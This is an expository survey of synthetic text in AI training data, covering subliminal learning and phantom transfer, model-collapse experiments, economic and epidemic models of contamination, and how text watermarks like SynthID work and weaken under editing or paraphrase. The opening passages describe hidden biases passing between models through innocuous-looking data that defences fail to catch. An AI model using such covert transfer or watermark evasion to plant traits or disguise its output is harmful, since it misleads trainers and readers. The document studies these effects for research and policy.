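The effect generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Telling the teacher to love cats slightly shifts the probabilities it gives to various numbers. A student with the same internal connections can learn to match those shifts by changing in a similar way, which also makes it favour cats. An unrelated model connects numbers and cats differently, so learning the same numbers need not make it favour cats.

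Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found further limits on subliminal learning. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. In the open models they tested, the effect was strongest when the added set was moderate in size, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

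The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. The figure was about 13% without the system prompt used in training.

Pretraining on the web meets few of these conditions. A new model usually starts from random parameters, training adjusts all of them, and the synthetic text comes from many unrelated models in many contexts. The risk is more realistic when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another version of the same model. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method, so outsiders cannot check whether the effect depends on LoRA in those models too.

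Traits that affect the meaning of a text can spread more widely. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes work in which a set of concise answers passed biases between model families, and no defence tested could reliably find those biases in the data. Web text could spread preferences in the same way if many pages came from models that shared them. An experiment with one biased teacher model does not show how strong the influence would be when the teacher's text is mixed with billions of other pages.

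### Small models and few generations

The language-model experiments that ran for several generations used models with at most 360 million parameters, while the studies with models of several billion parameters ran for only one generation. It is therefore risky to assume that a large model would behave like a small one over ten generations.

The small experiments could overstate or understate the danger. They overstate it when a weak model writes poor text and the next model learns from a tiny sample of it. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, for example, starts its chains of GPT-2 models with no more than 2,000 real samples. They may understate it when researchers fine-tune a pretrained model in each generation, because the model keeps much of what it learned from its original training data. Like the small models in the FineWeb comparison, the models in these experiments also have few rare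 facts to lose. And in the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, larger models can degrade more than smaller ones from the same synthetic data.

Ten generations are enough to reveal the damage under replacement. The effects of accumulation appear more slowly, and the language-model losses that Gerstgrasser and colleagues tabulate for it stop at the fourth generation. Average perplexity could stay flat over those four generations while facts that appear on only a handful of pages disappear. None of these experiments tracked individual rare facts across generations.

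Schaeffer and colleagues list what a realistic test should include: growing computing power and data, improving data quality, synthetic text that accumulates alongside human text, and a declining share of human text. The accumulation experiments come closest, but they kept model size fixed. Enough computing power exists for a larger test. Kang and colleagues used a little over 100,000 GPU-hours for more than 1,000 models, or roughly 100 hours each. At that rate, training a chain of ten such models would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, although each model would also have to write billions of tokens for the next.

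## Economic models of why contamination continues

The experiments don't settle how much unlabelled synthetic text harms later models. But even if every developer knew it was harmful, each might still have good reason to keep adding it to the web. Economists and other modellers have worked out when developers and the people who use their chatbots have reason to do so.

### Restraint among *n* firms

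The simplest model is a game among *n* firms. Each firm decides whether to restrain itself, by labelling its output or keeping it off the web. Restraint costs the firm *c*, in engineering work or lost customers. It also makes the web slightly better as training data, which is worth *v* to each firm, including the one that restrained itself.

A firm that restrains itself gains *v* − *c*, whatever the others do, so restraint is worthwhile for the firm only if *v* exceeds *c*. The group gains *nv* − *c* from each firm's restraint, so restraint is worthwhile for the group if *nv* exceeds *c*. When *c* lies between *v* and *nv*, each firm does better by not restraining itself, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all done so.

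Suppose there are ten firms, *v* is $1 million and *c* is $3.5 million. A firm that acts alone loses $2.5 million. If all ten act, each gains $6.5 million, but any one of them could then drop out and gain $9 million instead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a subgroup may gain even if only its own members pay. In this example four firms are enough, since each pays $3.5 million and gets $4 million back. The other six each get $4 million without paying. The four will stay in the agreement if each expects its departure to end it, because the remaining three would lose money by continuing. A fifth member has no such reason to stay, because leaving would raise its gain from $1.5 million to $4 million, and the others could punish it only by giving up their own gains. Voluntary agreements of this kind therefore tend to stay small.

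Mancur Olson (2008), in *collective action*, explains why larger groups find it harder to act in their common interest. A member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Small groups can also bargain, because each member notices what the others do. A handful of large developers therefore has some chance of reaching an agreement, while the millions of people who post chatbot text have almost none.

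Some firms may also gain more than others from cleaner data. If it is worth $5 million to one firm and $1 million to each of the other nine, the first firm will act alone and come out $1.5 million ahead. The others each get their $1 million without paying, which Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small". The large firm also stops once further restraint would cost it more than it gains, so the data is still less clean than the group would collectively choose.

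A firm whose tools write more of the web's synthetic text can do more to clean it up, but it also has more output to label or more customers to lose. Because the benefit and the cost grow together, a large share of the chatbot market does not by itself make a firm likely to act alone. The firm most likely to do so is one that gains a lot from training on clean data.

The value of restraint also depends on how many other firms have already stopped. In the theory of a fixed synthetic share, harm grows with the square of that share. If ten firms each supply a tenth of the synthetic text and human writing replaces whatever they withhold, the first firm to stop removes 19% of the original harm and the last removes 1%. The first four together remove 64%, so a small coalition can achieve more than it would if *v* were constant. But if four fifths of a firm's users move to a rival, as in the earlier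 dilution example, *v* falls to about a fifth of its value.

Olson's other route to collective action is a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member contributes. Some unions, for instance, have made membership a condition of employment. Reputation could work this way for AI firms. If labelling earned a firm $3 million in goodwill, the net cost would fall to $0.5 million and the firm would label even if nobody else did.

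*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) explains why firms may not adopt effective watermarks, statistical patterns that a firm puts into text as its model generates it. Without enforceable standards, firms have an incentive to adopt weak or symbolic schemes, which can earn much of the same goodwill as effective ones. A firm that moves first also risks paying for technology that soon becomes obsolete. If it publishes its detection tool, people can use the tool to learn how to remove or forge the mark.

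### When individuals delegate their work to AI

Baumann and colleagues model the people who use AI instead of the firms that sell it. In their "collaboration game", people meet in pairs to produce something together, such as a report or a class assignment. Each person does their part, does nothing, or hands their part to an AI.

Human work takes the worker *h* effort and produces a benefit of *b*, which the two partners split equally. AI work takes less effort, *g*, and produces a benefit of *a*, split the same way. Doing nothing takes no effort and produces no benefit. The table shows what a person gets from each combination.

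| Own choice | Partner works | Partner does nothing | Partner uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | *b* − *h* | *b*/2 − *h* | (*a* + *b*)/2 − *h* |
| Do nothing | *b*/2 | 0 | *a*/2 |
| Use AI | (*a* + *b*)/2 − *g* | *a*/2 − *g* | *a* − *g* |

The partner's contribution is the same whatever the person chooses, so it doesn't affect the choice. Leaving it out, working brings the person *b*/2 − *h*, using AI brings *a*/2 − *g*, and doing nothing brings zero. Without AI, people work if *b* exceeds 2*h* and otherwise do nothing. Baumann and colleagues call tasks where *b* exceeds 2*h* high-incentive and the rest low-incentive.

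Model collapse enters through the quality of AI work, which falls as more people use it:

*a* = *b* − *mx*

Here *x* is the share of the population using AI and *m* is the strength of collapse. People imitate those who do better, so the more rewarding choices spread. Everyone ends up using AI if it is still the best choice when nobody does anything else, which is the case when *m* is below a critical value:

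*m*_c = min(*b*, 2*h*) − 2*g*

The expression min(*b*, 2*h*) means the smaller of *b* and 2*h*. Collapse is weak below the critical value and strong above it. Combining this distinction with the two levels of incentive gives four types of task. The last column compares average welfare with and without AI for tasks where AI work is worth using.

| Type of task | Example | Long-run outcome | Change in welfare |
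|---|---|---|---|
| Low incentive, weak collapse | Automated transcription | Everyone uses AI | Gain of *b* − *m* − *g* |
| Low incentive, strong collapse | Personal websites | Some use AI, others do nothing | Gain of *g*(*b* − 2*g*)/*m* |
| High incentive, weak collapse | Support for medical diagnosis | Everyone uses AI | *h* − *g* − *m*, a gain or a loss |
| High incentive, strong collapse | Journalism, fiction | Some use AI, others work | Loss of *x*(*h* − *g*) |

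One of their examples of the last type has *b* = 4.5, *h* = 2, *g* = 1.5 and *m* = 2. Without AI everyone works, because *b* is more than twice *h*, and average welfare is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The first person to use AI saves 0.5 in effort with almost no loss of quality, and others follow. Because *m* is above its critical value of 4 − 3 = 1, collapse is strong and some people keep working.

AI use stops spreading when half the population has adopted it. At that point, AI work is worth 3.5 and human work is worth 4.5. A person who switches to AI saves 0.5 in effort but loses 0.5 because they bear half of the one-point drop in quality, so they gain nothing by switching. A human worker adds 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 to total welfare and an AI user adds 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. The average is 2.25, which is 10% lower than the 2.5 before anyone had AI.

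Average welfare rises at first and peaks at about 2.53, when an eighth of the population uses AI. It falls back to 2.5 when a quarter do, but adoption continues because each new user still gains. If quality falls linearly, the share of people using AI always ends up at four times the level that maximizes average welfare, as long as some people still work.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that AI always lowers welfare in tasks of this last type. If some people work and others use AI, the two choices must be equally rewarding, so an AI user's half of the quality loss equals the effort saved. The partner bears the other half and saves nothing. Each AI user therefore lowers total welfare by the effort they save, *h* − *g*. The argument holds for any curve, straight or not, on which quality falls as AI use rises from that point.

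Habits can increase the welfare loss from AI. Baumann and colleagues also consider people who split their time between a low-incentive task with weak collapse and a high-incentive task with strong collapse, and who must make the same choice in both. In their example, AI lowers welfare by 0.12 when people spend all their time on the high-incentive task. The loss grows to 0.75 when they spend 56% of their time on the low-incentive task, even though AI would be beneficial for that task alone. Above 62.5%, nobody would work without AI, and AI becomes beneficial overall.

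### How the result depends on its assumptions

Theorem 1 applies only if contamination does substantial harm. The next table uses the same costs and benefits as the worked example and varies only *m*.

| Strength of collapse, *m* | Share using AI | Value of AI work | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 3.5 | 2.25 |
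| 4 | 25% | 3.5 | 2.375 |

If contamination is harmless, everyone uses AI and welfare rises by 20%, from 2.5 to 3.0. AI stays beneficial until *m* reaches 0.5, which equals the effort AI saves. Welfare is lowest at the critical value, where AI is just good enough for everyone to use. If collapse is more severe than that, the loss shrinks because people go back to doing the work themselves. Nobody has measured *m* for any real task. In the planned mixtures described earlier, moderate amounts of synthetic text improved models, which would correspond to a negative *m*.

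Baumann and colleagues' model does not include filtering of synthetic text by trainers. If a filter reduces the harm, *m*, in proportion to the text it removes, removing half the synthetic text lowers *m* from 2 to 1. Welfare then falls from 2.25 to 2.0, because the better AI attracts everyone. The filter has to remove three quarters of the synthetic text before welfare returns to 2.5. With the 72% sensitivity measured for Open Pangram, welfare would be 2.44. With ProseLens's benchmark rate of 98.9%, it would be 2.98, almost as high as if contamination were harmless. In this model, a developer with an accurate filter could remove most of the problem.

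The main version of the model also assumes that AI work is never better than human work. The theorem needs only a weaker condition, that AI work is worse at the point where adoption stops. If AI work starts at 5 instead of 4.5 and *m* is still 2, three quarters of people use it and welfare falls further, to 2.125. AI raises welfare above 3.0 if, and only if, its work is still better than human work, which is worth 4, when everyone uses it. With *m* at 2, AI work would have to start above 6. The theorem does not cover this case, because nobody would still be doing the work by hand.

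In the economic model, AI quality depends on how many people use AI now and recovers as soon as they stop. On the web, quality would depend on text accumulated over years, so harm would arrive later, after people had formed habits, and would last longer. However, a developer whose new AI model turns out worse can keep selling the old one. A fall in *a* is therefore easier to interpret as lost potential improvement, or as an AI model gradually going out of date, than as a chatbot getting worse each month.

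The net loss of welfare also depends on the partner bearing part of the loss in quality. If AI users bore all of it, they would stop using AI when the quality loss equalled the effort saved, and welfare would return to its starting level of 2.5. Model collapse would then cancel the benefit of AI but do no further damage. Assuming that someone else bears part of the loss is reasonable for published writing, since many readers of web text get the lower quality without saving any effort, but it is less reasonable for private notes.

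Baumann and colleagues conclude that a stable mixture of human and AI work is a sign of harmful feedback rather than of the two complementing each other. This does not follow if people differ in *h*. Someone who enjoys writing has a low *h* and may keep doing it, while someone who finds it hard uses AI, and both can be better off even if *m* is zero.

They also leave out an effect that could make contamination worse. They assume that AI quality in each task depends only on AI use in that task, and that tasks affect one another only through people's habits. The pet-shop owner's article counts as a benefit if she would otherwise have published nothing. But the same language models serve shopkeepers and journalists and train on text from both, so her article could also slightly lower the quality of the help journalists get.

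### Contamination as an epidemic

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (June 2026) describes contamination as a disease that passes back and forth between two populations, AI models and text corpora. Contaminated models produce text that infects corpora, and contaminated corpora infect the models trained on them. A corpus recovers when someone filters it, and a model recovers when its developer retrains it on clean data. In the paper's preferred version of this framework, both can be infected again.

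As in the study of diseases, the outcome depends on a reproduction number, *R*₀:

*R*₀ = √[(*i*₁ × *i*₂)/(*r*₁ × *r*₂)]

Here *i*₁ is the monthly rate at which models infect corpora, *i*₂ is the rate at which corpora infect models, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates at which corpora and models stop being infectious, through cleaning or retirement. A small amount of contamination dies out if *R*₀ is below 1 and settles at a lasting level if *R*₀ is above 1. The baseline scenario has *i*₁ = 0.216, *i*₂ = 0.340, *r*₁ = 0.119 and *r*₂ = 0.090, which give an *R*₀ of 2.62. The optimistic scenario gives 1.10 and the pessimistic one 6.63.

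The paper varies all the rates at once to see which most influences *R*₀. Detection and removal of synthetic text has the most influence, with a sensitivity index of 0.324, followed by the rate at which corpora become contaminated (0.280) and the retraining of models on clean data (0.277). The lead is small, and the paper acknowledges that the ranking reflects the formula and the assumed ranges, not measurements. The inputs are also rough. The contamination rate, for example, comes from a trend through only six estimates of how common AI text is.

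The baseline value for detection, which is more informative than the ranking, is a detector sensitivity of about 85% multiplied by an assumed adoption rate of about 12% of platforms. Perfect detectors on the same 12% of platforms would lower *R*₀ only to about 2.4, while the existing detectors on every platform would bring it just below 1. In this model, getting people to use detectors therefore matters far more than improving them. However, the model treats its rates as constants and leaves out people's reasons for using a detector, whereas in the game among firms someone has to pay for each increase.

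The formula also assumes that models and corpora mix fairly evenly. In simulations with many connections between them, the equations explained more than 96% of the variation in infection levels. When a fifth of the models had ten times as much traffic as the others, this fell to 29%. A market with a few dominant chatbots looks more like the second case.

In the paper's experiments, a fresh copy of GPT-2 trained in each of seven rounds on a mixture of new human text and the previous model's output. Final perplexity on Wikipedia text was 33.5 with no synthetic text, 34.4 with a quarter, 35.9 with half, 38.6 with three quarters and 126.9 with only synthetic text. Nearly all the damage came between three quarters and all synthetic text. If the quality of AI work in the collaboration game followed a curve of this shape, with the same total fall of 2, between 75% and 100% of people would end up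 using AI. Welfare would be between 2.0 and 2.125, lower than if quality fell in a straight line, because the damage would come too late to discourage anyone from using AI.

Another set of runs tested whether synthetic text does less harm when it comes from several sources instead of one. When all the training text was synthetic, perplexity rose by 87.6 points with one source and by 85.6 with either three or five. Comparing one source with five gave a *p*-value of 0.047 in a one-sided test, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and 0.068 in a two-sided test. When half the text was human, the increases were almost the same, at 2.20 and 2.18 points. Every source was a version of GPT-2, and chatbots from different firms differ much more, so these runs are weak evidence about whether diversity helps.

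### A market model with faulty formulas

*The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026) tries to calculate how much a government should pay to correct the problem. It describes a market in which producers sell human or synthetic text to trainers, and defines an equilibrium of prices, purchases and contamination. The paper gives only proof sketches for its theorems, and two of its main formulas appear to be wrong.

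The first gives the best subsidy for human-written data as

*s* = *D*/(2*κ*)

where *D* measures how far generated text has drifted from human text, and *κ* is the cost of each unit of drift. For a given drift, doubling the cost of collapse therefore halves the subsidy. This is the reverse of what economists would expect, because a subsidy that corrects an externality should match the harm it prevents. A more costly collapse might lead the market to settle at a lower drift, but *D* already accounts for that. The derivation does not justify the result either. It has the effect of the subsidy on collapse costs growing with *κ*, which should make the subsidy larger.

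The second formula gives the best strength for a watermark:

*w* = (1 − *ψ*)*D*/(2*κψ*)

Here *ψ* is the share of watermarked text that detectors catch. According to the text, *w* equals the subsidy *s* when detection is perfect, but the formula gives zero at *ψ* = 1. The error may be in the factor 1 − *ψ*. In the derivation, the watermark acts as a subsidy of *ψw*, and setting this equal to *s* gives *w* = *s*/*ψ*, which does equal *s* at *ψ* = 1.

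The empirical part has similar problems. The paper describes a decline that is "logarithmic" in the number of generations, which would slow down over time, but its equation has quality falling by a constant percentage, about 4.5% per generation when half the data is synthetic. The paper also reports that a test on web text gave a coefficient of 0.181, close to the theory's prediction of 0.183. However, the 0.183 came from fitting a line to the paper's own runs, so the agreement does not test the theory.

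In the simulations, a subsidy set by the first formula lowers contamination from 41% to 22% and gives the largest welfare gain of the four policies. Mandatory disclosure of who or what wrote the data comes close. Given the errors, neither figure is a sound basis for policy, and the promised code is missing. The model builds on an older idea that is still useful, from George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Buyers who cannot recognise a good car will not pay extra for one, so owners of good cars stop selling. Writers of original text could face the same problem if trainers cannot distinguish it from synthetic text.

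### When people stop adding knowledge

The share of synthetic text can also rise because people write less. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms.

When people make an effort to learn, they gain knowledge about their own case and general knowledge that adds to a pool everyone uses. They benefit mainly from the knowledge about their own case. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system, but a public explanation of the fix mostly helps other people. An AI that gives good advice on individual cases therefore removes the main reason to learn, and with it the contribution to the pool.

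Acemoglu and colleagues measure shared knowledge by its precision, *X*. Each generation's learning adds *E* to this precision, and then the world changes a little, which makes some of the knowledge out of date. The precision *X*′ that the next generation inherits follows from

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *d*

where *d* reflects how fast the world changes. Better AI advice lowers *E*. A larger pool of shared knowledge raises it, because learning about a particular case is more useful to someone who understands the general principles.

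The long-run outcome depends on how strongly people respond to the rewards of learning. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, shared knowledge shrinks as AI improves but does not fall to zero. If effort falls by more than 4%, knowledge can keep shrinking toward zero. When shared knowledge (*X*) is small, halving it reduces the learning needed to maintain it to a quarter. But if effort falls by 6% for each 1% fall in the reward, the learning people actually do drops to an eighth, so knowledge keeps shrinking. Once AI advice is accurate enough, this happens however much knowledge people start with.

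Under mild conditions, welfare first rises and then falls as AI becomes more accurate. In the case with a trap, the best level of accuracy is close to the level that causes total collapse. As the community that pools its knowledge grows, the ratio of the best level to the collapse level approaches a value that is always above 80%. The optimal policy in the model is to suppress AI advice until shared knowledge has recovered and then to limit its accuracy permanently. A regulator who set this limit a quarter too high could therefore cause total collapse.

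These conclusions depend on strong assumptions. AI advice on a particular case is worthless without general knowledge, and in the basic model AI supplies none of that knowledge. The researchers relax the second assumption in two ways. If AI also helps people pool what they know, the results hold only as long as this effect does not grow too quickly with the AI's accuracy. If AI produces new general knowledge, the long-run level of general knowledge can no longer be zero, though better advice still lowers it. The researchers consider AI producing new knowledge realistic where a machine can check the output, as in games and formal proofs, and less so for ordinary web text.

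The analysis is purely theoretical, so it does not show how close any real field is to the trap. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that learning has this public benefit but treats whether a collapse region exists as a question for calibration. Acemoglu and colleagues do cite evidence for the first step. After ChatGPT's release, activity fell on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. Filtering out AI-generated text cannot recover what the rabbit breeder would have written if she stops publishing because visitors now ask a chatbot.

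*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024) studies this kind of competition between an AI system and a human forum that becomes more useful as more people take part. Baumann and colleagues summarise the result as showing that AI can help at first but eventually lower welfare by drawing people away from the forum. But an AI company and a forum are only two parties, so they can bargain as Olson's small groups do. In the scheme tested in *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), the company proposes questions for the forum's members to answer, and the forum chooses which to accept. Even with incomplete information about each other, the forum achieved up to 70% of the benefit possible with full information, and the company up to 63%.

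*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loop more directly. Each person starts with one independent piece of evidence and then repeatedly averages their own belief with those of the people they listen to. An AI trains on everyone's beliefs and reports a weighted average. People take this average into account, so the AI soon trains on beliefs it has already influenced. If the AI updates slowly, a range of weightings improves learning across a wide variety of social networks. If it updates too quickly, no range of weightings does this. The AI may still help in a particular network, but its developer would need to know that network well.

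Several AIs that each learn from people who know about one topic improve learning in every setting the researchers consider. Replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. This is a stronger argument for diversity than the GPT-2 runs provide, but it concerns systems that learn from different people, not several similar models trained on the same web. The economic model also assumes that no new evidence arrives after the start, which exaggerates the feedback.

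New human writing may not be enough to prevent this if the writers rely on AI. *Market Design for AI* (2026) describes a "curse of precision", in which people depend more on a better model, their work becomes more alike, and the next model learns less from that work. This can happen even if the developer keeps buying fresh text from people, so correctly labeling text as human-written would not solve the problem. The paper proposes an intermediary that negotiates with the AI firm on behalf of many creators and divides the royalties among them, because individual creators have too little bargaining power to secure a share of the value their work creates.

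## Tests and live trials of text watermarks

Labelling output is one form of restraint in the game among firms. A notice printed beside an article is lost when someone copies the text without it. A watermark is harder to lose because it is a pattern in the choice of words. Readers can't see the pattern, but anyone with the right key can test for it.

### Green words and red words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple scheme. Before the model chooses a token, a program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into "green" tokens, for instance half of the vocabulary, and "red" tokens. The split looks random, but the same key and previous token always produce the same split. The program then adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for every green token, and the model picks its next token in the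 usual way.

A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by *e*², or about 7.4. If green and red tokens were equally likely before, the model picks a green one 88% of the time. If the model gives a red token a 99.9% probability without the bonus, it still picks that token more than 99% of the time with it, so the bonus rarely makes the model write something wrong. In a stricter version, the model can use only green tokens. Sixteen tokens are then enough for detection, because sixteen tokens of human text would all be green only about once in 65,000 attempts. But the model has to write something else whenever the one correct word is red.

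Detection doesn't require the model. A program goes through the text, uses the key to work out which tokens were green at each point, and counts how many of them the text contains. It then calculates

*z* = (*G* − *γT*)/√[*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)]

where *T* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number of green ones and *γ* is the green share of the vocabulary. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, and half of the vocabulary is green. Someone who has never seen the key should use about 100 green tokens. If the program finds 130, *z* is (130 − 100)/√50, or about 4.2. By the usual normal approximation, roughly one human text in 90,000 would score that high by chance.

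Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a *z*-score threshold of 4, which in theory flags three human texts in 100,000. The real rate can be higher because the *z*-score is an approximation, as *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out. Repetitive pages are one likely cause, because if a page repeats a phrase that happens to be green, the program counts the same coincidence many times.

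The example also shows why length matters. When 65% of the tokens are green, *z* equals 0.3√*T*, which reaches 4 at about 178 tokens. The bonus changes fewer choices in more predictable text. If it raises the green share to only 55%, the same test needs 1,600 tokens.

### Tournament sampling

The green-word bonus changes how often the model uses each word, and a bonus large enough to make detection easy can lower the text's quality. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can avoid this on average. Dathathri, See and colleagues describe its central step, tournament sampling, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024).

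For each new token, a program combines the previous four tokens with the key to produce a random-looking number. It uses this number to give every token in the vocabulary several scores, each 0 or 1, with one score for each round of a tournament. In a three-round tournament, the program draws eight candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It pairs the candidates at random, and the one with the higher first score in each pair wins, with ties broken at random. The four winners compete on their second scores and the last two on their third. The final winner becomes the next token.

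An example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) shows why this leaves the model's word frequencies unchanged. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" are reasonable. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the tournament has one round. Half the time the two words have the same score, and their probabilities stay the same. A quarter of the time only "overcast" scores 1. It wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its probability rises to 84%. In the remaining quarter only "grey" scores 1, and "overcast" wins only if both candidates are "overcast", which happens 36% of the time. The average of 60%, 60%, 84% and 36% is 60%, the original probability of "overcast".

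The watermark is in the match between words and scores. In this example, the chosen word has a 62% chance of scoring 1, compared with 50% for a word chosen without the key. The increase is always a quarter of the chance that two draws from the model would give different words. If the model is 99% sure of "overcast", the chance of scoring 1 is only 50.5%, and if the model is certain, there is no signal.

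The detector averages the scores of all the tokens in a text over all rounds. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. More rounds provide more evidence per token, but each round reduces the randomness left in the model's choice of tokens, so later rounds add less evidence.

### The trial on Gemini

Google tested the method on users of its chatbot, Gemini. It sent a random fraction of their queries to a watermarked version of the model and about as many to the ordinary version. Dathathri and colleagues then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher for the watermarked version and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Google adopted the watermark.

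This result is based only on responses that users rated, so the effective sample is smaller than 20 million. A controlled test gave a similar result. Gemma 7B, a small open model, answered 3,000 questions with and without the watermark, and raters showed no significant preference between the two sets of answers on correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities. The watermark slowed the model by only 0.57%, and the relative delay would be smaller in a larger model.

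The live trial shows that a firm can watermark a popular chatbot without annoying its users, which removes one possible reason for firms not to watermark. It didn't test whether anyone could later detect the watermark in text on a web page. The published detection tests used open models with up to 7 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text detected a larger share of watermarked texts of a given length than the best earlier method that also preserves quality. Its advantage was largest when the model had little choice of words.

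In the configuration that Google tested, the watermark leaves each answer as good as before but makes answers to the same question vary somewhat less. Dathathri and colleagues could reduce this effect, but only with weaker detection or more computing. The effect matters for training data because loss of variety is one of the harms that people fear from synthetic text. A watermark could therefore slightly worsen the problem it is meant to help with.

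### Where SynthID runs in 2026

Google DeepMind announced the text version of SynthID, its watermarking tool, in May 2024 (*Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*, 2024) and released it as open source that October (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). By August 2026, Google was using SynthID in most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to the news site Information Age.

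Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text with its own key. The company introduced the watermark to comply with EU law but applies it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support the watermark, including Claude Fable 5.2 and several models released before the rule took effect. The watermark also covers text that customers get through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain, and by default marks only text for users in the EU.

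Google opened a SynthID detector to the public in October 2026. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes it as a detector for images and videos, and reports that it will soon work with Apple's models. *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) adds that the detector accepts audio, and that the watermarked content includes material from OpenAI and Nvidia. The 180 billion items are mainly images and videos, so the figure does not show how much text on the web is watermarked.

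### Short, predictable and edited text

OpenAI published measurements for textGrain in October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% of passages twice as long. OpenAI had set the detector to flag about 1% of unmarked texts. The pet-shop owner's 600 words on rabbits should therefore be easy to recognise if she posts them unchanged. Many web pages are much shorter, and the survey by Visokay and colleagues included pages with as few as 80 words.

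Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where there is less choice of wording. Anthropic gives the same reason for the weak signal in factual passages and computer code. The problem may grow because, according to Dathathri and colleagues, larger or more advanced models tend to vary less in their choice of the next word. Training a chatbot on human ratings can also narrow its choices.

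Editing weakens the signal too. OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words in a passage had changed. Paraphrasing and translation also weaken SynthID-Text. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) tested it against four kinds of alteration and proposed adding a second signal that depends on meaning. The second signal raised the average F1 score, which combines missed texts and false alarms, by 11.1%.

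For training data, the effect of these losses depends on who edits the text. If the pet-shop owner rewrites half the article from experience, losing the watermark does little harm, because much of the page is now her own writing. If another program rewords the article, the page is just as synthetic as before, but its watermark may no longer be detectable.

The opposite error occurs when a person writes a text and a model only edits or translates it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases could add an AI signature to them. Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too few of the model's word choices to detect, but a translation carries a full watermark because Claude chooses every word. If the rabbit breeder has Claude translate her winter-feeding notes into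 English, a trainer that discards watermarked text will lose them.

### What a trainer would need

Chatbot companies are adding watermarks mainly so that people can check individual texts. But a company cleaning its training data has to test billions of pages, most of them written by humans or generated by other firms' models. A study for the European Commission (2026) judges text-marking methods by five criteria, two of which bear directly on cleaning training data: accessibility, or how easily people can run a check and interpret the result, and interoperability, or whether one approach could detect text from any provider.

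Cost should not be an obstacle, because the detector only looks up scores and needs no large model. Suppose a trainer tests the 9.7 billion documents that remained after the Olmo 3 team's deduplication, with 1,000 tokens in each and 30 scores per token. At 10 million scores a second, one processor core would need about 8,000 hours. At four cents an hour, that comes to roughly $320, plus the cost of splitting the text into tokens. The commercial detector priced earlier would cost about $3.6 billion for the same documents.

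False positives from a watermark test are also less worrying than those from an ordinary detector, which may reject a whole style of human writing. Whether a watermark test flags a human text depends on a secret key unrelated to the text's style, so false positives should be spread almost evenly across human writing, except for repetitive pages. A model trainer could lose 1% of human pages this way with little effect on the corpus.

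The test also depends less on the text being in English. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text works consistently across languages, whereas a trained detector does badly on languages missing from its training data.

The main obstacle is access to detectors and keys, which AI labs tightly control, according to *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026). Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and certain other groups, and to selected companies that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations. Neither arrangement is meant for a competitor that wants to remove AI-generated text from a web crawl.

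The labs have a reason for this secrecy, since open access makes a watermark easier to remove or forge. Forgery could also harm training data by leading trainers to throw away human-written pages.

Sharing all the keys would create a smaller problem, because a trainer would have to run a separate test for each firm's key and the false positives would add up. Ten tests that each wrongly flag 1% of human pages would together flag nearly 10% of them. Cutting each test's false positive rate to 0.1% would bring the total back to about 1%, but under the green-word scheme a text would then need to be about three quarters longer to be detected as often.

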